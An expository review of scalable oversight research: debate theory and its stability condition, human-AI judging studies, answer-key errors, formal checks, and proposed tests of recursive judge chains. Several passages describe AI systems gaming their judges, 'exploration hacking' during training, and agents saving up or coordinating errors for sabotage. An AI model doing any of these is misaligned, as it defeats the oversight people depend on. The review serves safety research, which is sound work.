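Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Because ρ is larger than one, later rounds count for more. If ρ is 4, the last round has full weight, the one before it has a quarter, and the one before that has a sixteenth. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with a draw from Bob's first probability.

In the example of 100 steps with one false, Bob can give every step a probability of 99 per cent. If Alice picks a step and says this is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is sound and loses 0.99 when it is false. Over all 100 steps, her gains of 99 × 0.01 cancel her loss of 0.99. She also averages zero if she says "too high". So a flaw that she can't locate no longer gives her an advantage, whereas in the older form of debate it won her 99 contests out of 100.

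This works only if Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. If she could be certain that one step was sound and Bob could not, she could pick that step every time and collect 0.01. Training both sides from the same model, as Kenton and colleagues did in their simpler debates, should help keep their knowledge equal.

### The stability condition

A dishonest Bob can use a similar trick. Suppose all 100 steps are sound, but Bob says the conclusion is false because exactly one unknown step is wrong. He again gives each step a 99 per cent probability of being sound. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each step. Alice can pick any step and truthfully say that his probability is too low, but she gains only 0.01.

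The stability condition limits how much small errors about the parts can change the whole. Suppose each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε, and the errors may coincide in any way. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε:

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with research on a drug. Two thirds of the studies find that the drug works, and the debate is about whether most do. To overturn that majority, errors would have to affect at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If each study is wrong with probability ε, the majority is therefore wrong with probability at most 4ε, and ρ is 4. But if only 51 of 100 studies favoured the drug, a single error could remove the majority, and ρ would be 51. In the argument that needs all 100 steps, ρ is 100.

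Every split meets the condition for some value of ρ, because ρ never has to exceed the number of parts. But a large ρ makes the guarantee almost useless. In a debate of d + 1 rounds, the main theorem has two halves:

- If the splits are ρ-stable and Alice can correctly answer every smaller claim, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever Alice does, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Bob can make the margin η smaller by doing more computation.

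If Alice always lies, Bob can limit her payoff to η, so she does better by being honest as long as η is small enough. The researchers then show that if both debaters use nearly the best strategies, with Bob choosing his in response to Alice's, she will answer almost all questions correctly. This holds only if questions without a stable argument are very rare.

With four rounds, the guaranteed minimum reward for honesty is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and one in 100 million when ρ is 100. Training has to detect that difference, and the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, which is 64 debates in the first case and a million in the second. When ρ equals the number of parts, the protocol is no better than picking parts at random, so it isn't useful for claims that depend on tiny changes in their parts.

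The stability condition protects true arguments from being wrongly defeated. If an argument is unstable, a capable Bob can still defeat it when it is false, but may also defeat it when it is true. In assisted evaluation, instability therefore leads to wrongly rejected outputs, not false acceptances.

### From the theorem to real debates

The theorem shows that Bob has a good strategy, but not that training will find it. The construction in the proof requires the right answers at every stage, so nobody could run it. The bound on Bob's effort also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the current authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

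The guarantee also applies to average rewards, not to each verdict, and it treats the person's judgement in the last round as the truth. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of small claim, Bob earns more by predicting their mistake than by giving the true probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

Whether the theorem is useful depends on how often important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a natural condition in science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. In their view, people should distrust an argument that depends precisely on many imprecise claims. Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic in 2020. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify. The condition fails most clearly for mathematical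 proofs, since one false step ruins a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to proof-checking software and debating only the rest.

If the hospital's records survive only when all forty steps of the plan work, ρ is 40. But the hospital could keep the old database running until staff have restored the new one from a backup and compared the two. Most single mistakes would then do no lasting damage, and an argument that the records are safe would be much more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about code, where Alice can provide many tests, none of them decisive. Stability therefore depends partly on how someone does the work, and a developer can ask for work that is easier to defend.

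A stable argument can still rest on bad evidence. If each drug study has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and ρ is 4, the condition allows up to a 40 per cent chance that the conclusion is wrong. With 100 studies whose errors were independent, the actual chance would be less than one in a thousand. It could approach 40 per cent only if many studies were wrong for the same reason, such as a faulty measurement they all used. Bob can allow for this when he assigns his probabilities, but only if he knows about the measurement.

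## What happens as tasks get harder

Debate is meant for questions too hard for a judge to settle alone. "Harder" can mean that unaided people are less accurate, that the output is longer, or that the model that produced it is further ahead of the judge. These often occur together, so it can be difficult to tell which caused a change in the results.

### Three kinds of difficulty

On tasks where unaided people are less accurate, they have less knowledge that could expose a mistake, so their correction rate (q0) starts out low. For example, on the questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest, raters without help corrected fewer than one in five of its mistakes. Whether the assistant also makes more errors depends on why people struggle. An obscure point of law may be hard for both, but the five-minute reading limit in Bowman and colleagues' experiment made the story questions harder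 only for the people.

A longer output leaves the judge less time for each part, so they are more likely to miss a single wrong step. The assistant also has more chances to go wrong. The judge is still just as able to judge one step, so more time or more reviewers would help, unless nobody could understand the step.

As an assistant becomes more capable than the judge, it makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it stops making tend to be those the judge could have caught. Suppose an assistant gets 30 of 100 items wrong and the judge corrects 12 of them. A better assistant gets 10 wrong, and the judge corrects 2. The correction rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, but the number of uncorrected mistakes also falls, from 18 to 8. The final verdicts can therefore improve while the correction rate falls, though the lower rate means they depend more on the assistant and less on the judge.

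Researchers can vary how much stronger the overseen model is than its overseer by pairing models of different strengths. Burns and colleagues found that in chess, larger student models recovered less of the gap between their supervisor's performance and what they could achieve when trained on correct labels, but they recovered more of it on language tasks. Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight generally succeeds less often as the overseen model's lead over its overseer grows. Both studies used models in place of people.

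### When the AI is the better judge

Most of the evidence about people comes from comparing separate studies. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together did the same task. To compare experiments with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive g means people and AI together did better than the alternative.

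| Experiments | People and AI together, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of the two | −0.23 |
| Those where people were better than the AI | People alone | +0.46 |
| Those where the AI was better than people | AI alone | −0.54 |

In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers changed the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same.

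| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people overruled the AI on the hotel reviews, they introduced four more mistakes than they corrected for every 100 reviews. On the birds, the AI made 27 mistakes per 100 pictures, and people corrected at least 17 of them.

This comparison is more informative than the averages, because experiments with a stronger AI may also have differed in many other ways. But it still changes two things at once, because the AI's accuracy was held constant and the task people found harder was also the one where the AI was more accurate than they were.

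The type of task matters too. Assisted evaluation usually ends in a choice between fixed options, such as accepting or rejecting a plan. On tasks of this kind, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an average g of −0.27. On tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, they did better, with an average g of +0.19, though that gain could be due to chance.

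People will find it harder to improve on an assistant's verdicts as assistants get better. In the earlier notation, they improve on them only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce:

(1 − a)·q0 > a·(1 − q1)

Suppose the correction rate is 40 per cent. If the assistant is right 73 per cent of the time, a person can reject almost 15 per cent of its right answers before the final answers become less accurate than the assistant's alone. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, they can reject only about 2 per cent. The correction rate will probably also fall as the assistant improves, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to catch. A developer who cared only about average accuracy would at some point remove the person, and lose a check on those mistakes.

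*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to repeat the review for generative AI, covering 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second gap is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. It also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone.

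Teams did better in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison across studies doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The law students who reviewed court files didn't divide the work this way and still did slightly better than a more accurate assistant, so a loss isn't inevitable.

The new review is itself vulnerable to errors in assisted judgement because AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers. A mistake at an early stage can affect everything after it. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another family audit more, but they acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

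### Finding a flaw in a program

A large lead would matter less if judging were much easier than doing, as recursive reward modelling assumes. Sinha, Goel and colleagues tested this with 324 faulty programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site, in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025). They gave a model the problem and a program, told it the program was wrong, and asked for an input that would make the program fail. For example, if a program sorts lists correctly except when a number appears twice, any list with a repeated number will do. The researchers then ran the faulty program and the official solution on the model's input to see whether their outputs differed.

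The table shows each model's best result, either from a prompt alone or with the ability to run code, next to the share of the problems it could probably solve. The researchers estimated that share from each model's contest rating instead of having it solve the problems.

| Model | Problems it could probably solve | Faulty programs it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 3.7% |
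| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 8.6% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 48.7% | 8.9% |

The strongest model could solve about seven times as many problems as the weakest, but it broke only about twice as many programs. Showing o3-mini a correct solution raised its score to only 9.3 per cent. Saunders and colleagues found the opposite pattern with summaries, where critiques improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticize.

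These mistakes were unusually well hidden. Sinha and colleagues removed programs that random inputs could break within a minute, and favoured those that had passed many tests or come from expert programmers. Half of the programs had passed at least 17 tests before failing one. The result therefore shows that judging can be harder than doing for mistakes that survive earlier checks, which are the ones that matter most in a chain of judges. It doesn't show that judging is harder in general.

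To look for an effect of difficulty within the experiment, the researchers also divided the programs into five groups by the difficulty of the problem, and did the same for the skill of the programmer and the number of tests passed. None of these clearly predicted whether the two best models would find a counterexample, and neither did the length of the problem or program. But each group had only about 65 programs, and a typical method found counterexamples for perhaps five of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate trend.

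The models in this experiment are now old. *CodeHacker* (2026), a later study of the same kind of task, reports that models trained to reason at length are far better than others at breaking faulty programs. It also describes submissions that passed a contest's original tests but still contained bugs. Current models would probably break many more than 9 per cent of Sinha and colleagues' programs, but that alone wouldn't show that models had become as good at finding flaws as at solving problems.

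### Judging research proposals

Running a program on an input shows whether it fails on that input, but the quality of a research proposal can't be tested this way. OpenAI claimed in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of that evaluation by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human experts.

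Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of others only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68 per cent among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

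Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Proposals with similar scores are harder to choose between, so this allows easier and harder choices to be compared within one experiment. Among proposals that answered different questions, agreement was 64 per cent for pairs with any difference in score and 79 per cent for pairs at least two points apart. The estimate of 77 per cent for experts therefore applies to relatively easy choices, and experts would presumably agree less on closer ones.

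Even on these pairs, Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance, and no other model's score could be distinguished from chance. That includes Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals. This doesn't settle whether judging is easier than doing, since a model can write a proposal without writing a good one. With more reasoning, Fable 5's score rose from 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting to 60 per cent at its highest. Some of its remaining mistakes came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although its instructions warned against this.

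The lowest-scoring model chose the proposal that the researchers preferred only about 41 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, that could be chance. It could also mean that the model had different standards from the researchers. The test can't show whose standards were better, because its correct answers are the researchers' opinions.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even questions with a single right answer can have a wrong answer key. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from leading researchers. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right.

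The model had at first appeared to miss several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who wrote those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, the model's answer turned out to be right in every case.

A larger audit suggests that this is common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six sets of physics questions. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was faulty, and in 95 the grading was wrong, often because the software didn't recognise an equivalent formula. Only 19 were mistakes by the model. On one set, removing faulty questions and correcting the grading raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent.

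For four of the six sets, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had disagreed with the answer key. This audit can miss wrong answers that match a wrong key, so some may still be counted as correct, and the corrected scores could be slightly too high.

Errors in the answer key distort the correction rate more as the assistant improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 per cent of questions, independently of the assistant. If the assistant is wrong on 20 per cent of questions, about one in six of the answers the key marks wrong are right. If the assistant is wrong on only 1 per cent, about five in six are. At that 1 per cent error rate, a perfect judge who accepted every right answer and corrected every real mistake would appear to correct only about 16 per cent of mistakes.

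This is a serious problem for sandwiching experiments. Once a model errs less often than the experts, a person who seems to over-rely on it may have been right to believe it. Chandra and colleagues could still settle each dispute because the physicists could recognise their own errors when they looked again.

### Checks that don't rely on opinion

Some tasks have a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Lean, for example, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules and results already proved. Persuasiveness can't help a wrong step pass, so the share of wrong proofs accepted is close to zero. This makes Aksu's Λ so large that a single check can offset the errors from combining a great many parts.

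The three kinds of difficulty have little effect on the verdict of this kind of check. Lean applies the same rules to a proof of ten steps and a proof of a million, however much more capable the author is than its readers. AI agents have used such checks to do what people could not. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, for which OpenAI released a formal proof alongside its solution in September 2026. An AI solution to a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of connections in random networks, also has a version in Lean.

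*Learning to Disprove* (2026) applies the same idea to counterexamples. One model proposes a counterexample to a mathematical claim in ordinary language, and a second model must prove in Lean that it works. After the researchers trained both models, the system succeeded on its first attempt 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25.4 per cent for the best alternative they tested. A bad proposal wastes some computing time but can't cause a false alarm, because Lean won't accept a proof that it works.

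An outside check can also make a weak critic more useful. In one of Sinha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 wrote code that ran faulty programs on many random inputs and compared their outputs with a solution's. It broke 4.0 per cent of the programs when it had to write the solution itself, and 15.1 per cent when it could use the official one. When models that wrote their own solution submitted an input that didn't break the program, the usual cause was a mistake in that solution.

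People still have to decide what to prove. The hospital's reviewer could ask for a proof that the software copies every record from the old database to the new one. If the formal statement leaves out backups, Lean will accept the proof even though the plan doesn't include any. The reviewer then judges a short statement instead of a long plan. This is usually much easier, but a mistake in the statement carries over to every proof that relies on it.

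Many important judgements have no formal statement. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a checkable calculation only late in the work, after choosing a theory and a question worth asking. In their experience, AI agents asked to suggest new problems focus on details that people may find uninteresting, so human experts still have to set the direction. No equivalent of Lean can check that choice, so it rests on opinions like those of the safety researchers, who at first agreed little more often than chance.

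## What would show that recursion is stable

The judges at the top of a chain decide whether the work there looks right, so the chain can fail without anyone noticing. To test for stable recursion, researchers need tasks whose answers they know and the judges don't, and they need to count errors at every level. None of the experiments described so far did both over several rounds of training. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) describes AI reviewers of scientific papers that learned from AI-written reviews over two rounds. Their ratings bunched together and their reviews became more alike, but the paper doesn't show whether they missed more flaws.

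### An experiment with three levels

The following design is a synthesis. It combines parts of published experiments, but none of those researchers ran it as a whole.

At level 1, people judge a system's outputs without help, and their verdicts train an assistant. At level 2, people use that assistant to judge a stronger system on harder tasks, and their verdicts train a second assistant. At level 3, people use the second assistant to judge a third system. The test needs three levels because two would give only one error ratio, which can't show whether the ratio is changing. A separate team holds the right answers and never uses them to choose an assistant or decide when to stop training. Suitable tasks include programs with hidden tests and proofs that software can check.

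The researchers run two copies of the chain. In one, they change 50 of every 1,000 level-1 verdicts from right to wrong before training, for example by approving plans that have no backup. The other copy keeps the people's verdicts, including their natural errors. Any extra errors at later levels of the altered chain probably come from the planted ones. To find shared errors, the researchers also record the assistant's own verdict on every item. At level 1, this verdict comes from an untrained copy of the assistant, and nobody sees it. The researchers then measure how much more often the assistant and the person are both wrong than would be expected by chance.

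The results might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Errors per 1,000 verdicts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Error ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 80 | 70 | 0.80, 0.88 |
| Planted | 50 | 30 | 45 | 0.60, 1.50 |
| Shared, beyond chance | 30 | 40 | 52 | 1.33, 1.30 |

At level 1, the person and the assistant are each wrong on 100 items and both wrong on 40. They would both be wrong on 10 by chance, so they share 30 more errors than expected.

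In this chain, the planted error shrinks at first and then grows, and a two-level experiment would have missed the growth. Shared errors grow at both steps, so the assistant catches a smaller share of what people miss each time. A developer who counted only natural errors would think the chain was stable.

Planted errors need separate treatment because they may differ from natural ones, as the bugs that contractors planted for CriticGPT did. In a test described in *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared two research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and the paper calls even their measured accuracy optimistic, because a real proposal may have several interacting flaws and no clean version to compare it with.

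### Worse judges or harder work

An error ratio above one may mean that the judges got worse or that the work got harder to judge. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, analyse a similar ambiguity in AI systems that improve themselves. They prove that if each version of the improvement procedure works only on its own version of the system, no number of runs can separate the procedure's effect from the system's. They propose a swap test, which applies an earlier and a later procedure to the same starting point with the same budget.

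For a chain of judges, the equivalent is to have judges from both levels assess the same outputs. Suppose the error rate rises from 10 per cent at level 1 to 12 per cent at level 2. If level-1 judges get 18 per cent of the level-2 outputs wrong, the new assistant helped and the rise came from harder outputs. If they get only 9 per cent wrong, the new assistant made people's judgement worse. Researchers rarely run this kind of comparison. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, and only four had run a proper swap test.

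The right answers also have to come from a source that doesn't share the judges' errors. Let λ measure how strongly the answer key shares the judges' bias, with 0 for not at all and 1 for completely. Then, on average:

measured improvement − true improvement = λ × increase in the bias

If training raises the judges' bias by 10 points and the answer key shares half of it, the test will show 5 points of improvement that never happened. Using an AI judge from another company doesn't guarantee that λ is 0, because models from different companies share many mistakes.

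Selection can also make assistants seem to improve when they haven't. Suppose a developer tries 99 new assistants, none better than the current one, and adopts each one that beats the highest score so far. Chen and colleagues calculate that the developer will adopt about four of them through luck alone. A control chain trained on shuffled verdicts would help show how much of the measured progress comes from this selection effect.

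### Results that would count against stability

If recursion is stable, judges at each level should make fewer mistakes than judges from the level below on the items the assistant gets wrong. But in Shi and colleagues' study, raters who saw Sonnet's three suggestions made 1.25 times as many mistakes as unaided raters on the items Sonnet got wrong. The same result in a randomised chain would be strong evidence against stability.

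This test is demanding because anyone who gives weight to the assistant's verdict will tend to do worse on the items where that verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues' raters came closest to passing when they saw only evidence, but their ratio of about 0.94 was too close to one to be sure of any gain. A chain could fail this test and still make fewer errors overall if its assistants kept improving, but the people would be catching less.

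The ratio must also stay below one as tasks get harder. Researchers could group items by how often unaided people fail on them, by length, and by how far the system is ahead of its judges, then calculate the ratio for each group. A ratio above one in the hardest group would count against stability even if the average were below one. Errors can switch from shrinking to growing past a threshold, so stability on easy tasks doesn't guarantee stability on slightly harder ones.

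Next, the researchers should train each system to win the judges' approval and then measure again. If approval rises and accuracy doesn't, the chain has failed. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found this in small Qwen models that answered school mathematics problems, judged their own answers and learned from the verdicts. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were right stayed near 20 per cent. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the models answer without reasoning, and the gap was much smaller when they could reason. Still, when judges from three model families had to agree unanimously to accept an answer, they accepted 55 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers. In one setting in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), acceptance of answers to unseen problems similarly rose from 57 to 91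 per cent, with no detectable gain in the accuracy of the model's most likely answers.

One change to the judge made a large difference. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, it accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers instead of 71.9. A judge whose answer is truly independent will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so on those problems:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

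Zhou's judge could solve about 93 per cent of the problems, so the limit was 7 per cent. For a judge who could solve only 10 per cent, the limit would be 90 per cent, and scalable oversight is meant for judges like that.

### Better than trusting the model

Finally, the chain must do better than trusting the model, which is the open consultancy baseline. If the final judges are no more accurate than the system they judge and catch few of its serious mistakes, the levels add work but don't provide oversight.

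Accuracy alone can't settle this. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually tell the truth, so OpenTrust would beat methods that pair a weak judge with a strong model, although it involves no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth. Let p(true) be the judge's belief in the model's answer when the model argues for the right one, and p(false) the judge's belief when it argues for the wrong one. The agent score difference is:

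log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities, about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes both models completely. A score of zero or less means that the model gains nothing by being truthful, so training a chain on such verdicts would not reward honesty.

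The score can be misleading too. A judge who believes truthful models with probability 0.3 and lying ones with probability 0.2 gets about 0.41, better than the first judge, while doubting most true answers. An average score can also hide a group of questions on which lying earns more reward than telling the truth, and training would teach models to lie on them. Researchers therefore need the score for each type of question, as well as the judges' accuracy.

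Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models arguing, some with a calculator. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. Consultancy, in which the judge could question a single model, did worse than having the judge ignore the model. The researchers had to instruct the models to argue for wrong answers, so the results depend on how well a model following that instruction imitates a dishonest one.

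### How many cases a test needs

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 300 cases without an error, researchers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. They would need 3,000 error-free cases to lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, and 300,000 to lower it to 0.001 per cent.

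Three hundred clean cases may not be enough even to show that errors shrink. In the earlier example of voting on each part of a task, with the work split into 50 parts, errors shrink only if the error rate is below about 0.7 per cent. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 450 clean cases.

Only flawed outputs can be used to measure false acceptances. If 2 per cent of outputs are flawed, researchers have to collect 15,000 outputs to get 300 flawed ones. Planting flaws is quicker, but the limit on the false-acceptance rate then applies only to flaws like the planted ones. The cases must also be independent. If the 300 cases are 30 flaws in ten versions each, and judges always treat the versions of a flaw alike, the limit is about 10 per cent instead of 1.

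Measuring an error ratio takes more data than measuring one error rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10 to 8 per cent, researchers need about 3,200 verdicts at each level. A fall from 1 to 0.8 per cent is the same ratio but needs about 35,000. Existing studies are far smaller. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reported a 5.3-point rise in the correction rate based on only 76 items. Reliably detecting a rise of that size would take about 950 items in each group if the groups judged separate items.

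Researchers also have to repeat the whole chain, because thousands of verdicts from one chain can't show whether a second chain would behave the same way. Of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement that Chen and colleagues examined, 22 per cent had independently evaluated two or more complete runs.

### Finding enough right answers

An AI judge could supply all these verdicts cheaply, and researchers could use a smaller set of human-checked answers to correct its bias. The estimate would be:

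accuracy = judge's average score on all items + average of (true score − judge's score) on checked items

If the AI judge accepts 82 per cent of all answers but its scores on the human-checked answers are 8 points too low, the corrected estimate is 90 per cent. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can cut the number of human-checked answers needed by more than half, however many AI verdicts it uses.

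To see why, suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and the judge grades 90 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers correctly. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. Half its rejections are mistakes, so a rejection reveals little. The largest possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones:

share of human-checked answers still needed ≥ 1 − ρ²

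In this example ρ² is about 0.39, so researchers who needed 1,000 checked answers without the judge would still need about 610 with it. On real benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was usually well under half when the judge and the model had similar ability. The limit holds no matter how often the judge agrees with the right answers.

The limit applies when judging is about as hard as the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the number of checked answers needed could in principle fall to a twentieth. AI judges can therefore save a lot of work at the lower levels of a chain, but much less at the top, where the system may be as good as any judge.

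*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another correction, which uses the judge's rates of true and false acceptance to adjust the estimate. These rates can go out of date. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and the model is right 80 per cent of the time. If training raises false acceptance to 60 per cent but accuracy doesn't change, a correction based on the old rates will show accuracy rising to 91 per cent.

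Experts who can't give the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, might know that a patient doesn't have a heart condition without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial answers. Each multiple-choice question goes to a randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the option in their own field is right. Let K be the number of options, and q the share of ruled-out options that the model also avoided. Then:

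accuracy = (K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90 per cent of the time is right about 70 per cent of the time. Each partial answer carries less information than a full one, so matching 1,000 full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many partial ones, where K is the number of options, or about 3,900 here. Any error in q, the rate at which the model avoids the ruled-out option, triples in the accuracy estimate. The method assumes that the specialists' rejections are correct and that exactly one option is right. It could therefore help test a chain on medical diagnoses, but it doesn't fit a forty-page plan with an unknown number of flaws.

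### A safety case built on debate

No experiment can collect 300,000 checked cases of work that takes an expert a week. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely mainly on theory instead. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a given purpose. Theirs concerns a somewhat superhuman AI researcher in a sealed data centre. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a paper, and then its developers reset the data centre. The danger is that the paper contains false results. The argument makes four claims:

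1. Debate training has brought the system close to the best possible play.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a chosen limit during use, because training continues.
4. Errors that rare can't cause unacceptable harm.

The third claim resembles stable recursion, since it puts a lasting limit on the error rate, though for one system instead of a chain.

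The first claim fails if the system avoids trying certain arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. There is also no proof that ordinary training finds the best play. The second claim holds only if people judge small claims without much systematic error and the debate's answers stay correct despite small errors in the parts. Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence of this stability condition blank, and a later theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assumes the condition. A false argument might also succeed by using one term in two senses in different branches, because a judge who sees only one branch can't notice.

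The fourth claim depends on how errors combine. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions, and an agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent takes 10,000 actions. It will make about ten errors, and if they are independent, making 50 is practically impossible. But an agent might save its errors for a few runs, or coordinate them with other copies. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre partly for this reason, and they limit the argument to settings where a few errors can't do great damage. They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

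*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Following that practice for a chain of judges would mean continuing to measure error ratios as the systems and tasks change.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Buhl, Pfau, Irving and Bowkis, considers a series of AI agents in which each generation helps assess the safety of the next. Each assessment must estimate whether the next agent is safe, and also whether people will be able to check that agent's research well enough to assess the one after it. A safety case for one system leaves out the second estimate.

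### Tasks with no known answer

All the proposed tests need right answers, but the work that most needs oversight often has none. Buhl and colleagues list this as a possible flaw in their argument, since people who judge well in mathematics may judge badly where nobody can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* focuses particularly on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely but wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. A chain of judges tested against expert opinion in 1880 would have scored well by agreeing that the aether existed.

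Experiments eventually corrected the physicists. The paper argues that AI safety research can't rely on the same process, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

The paper also suggests narrowing the gap with sandwiching, or with research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, whose outcomes the researchers know but the model doesn't. Researchers can also have one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

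These tasks still have known answers, so success on them doesn't prove that a method works where no answer is known. But researchers can test whether results carry over from one kind of task to another. They could measure error ratios on programs and proofs, use them to predict the ratios on completed research projects, and only then look at the outcomes. If the predictions failed, researchers would have little reason to extend them to work that nobody can check. If the predictions succeeded on several kinds of task, extending them would be more reasonable, but it would still assume that the uncheckable work doesn't differ in some way that matters.

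A chain in which errors grew on checkable tasks would be harder to defend, because its supporters would have to explain why the same judges would do better on tasks that can't be checked.
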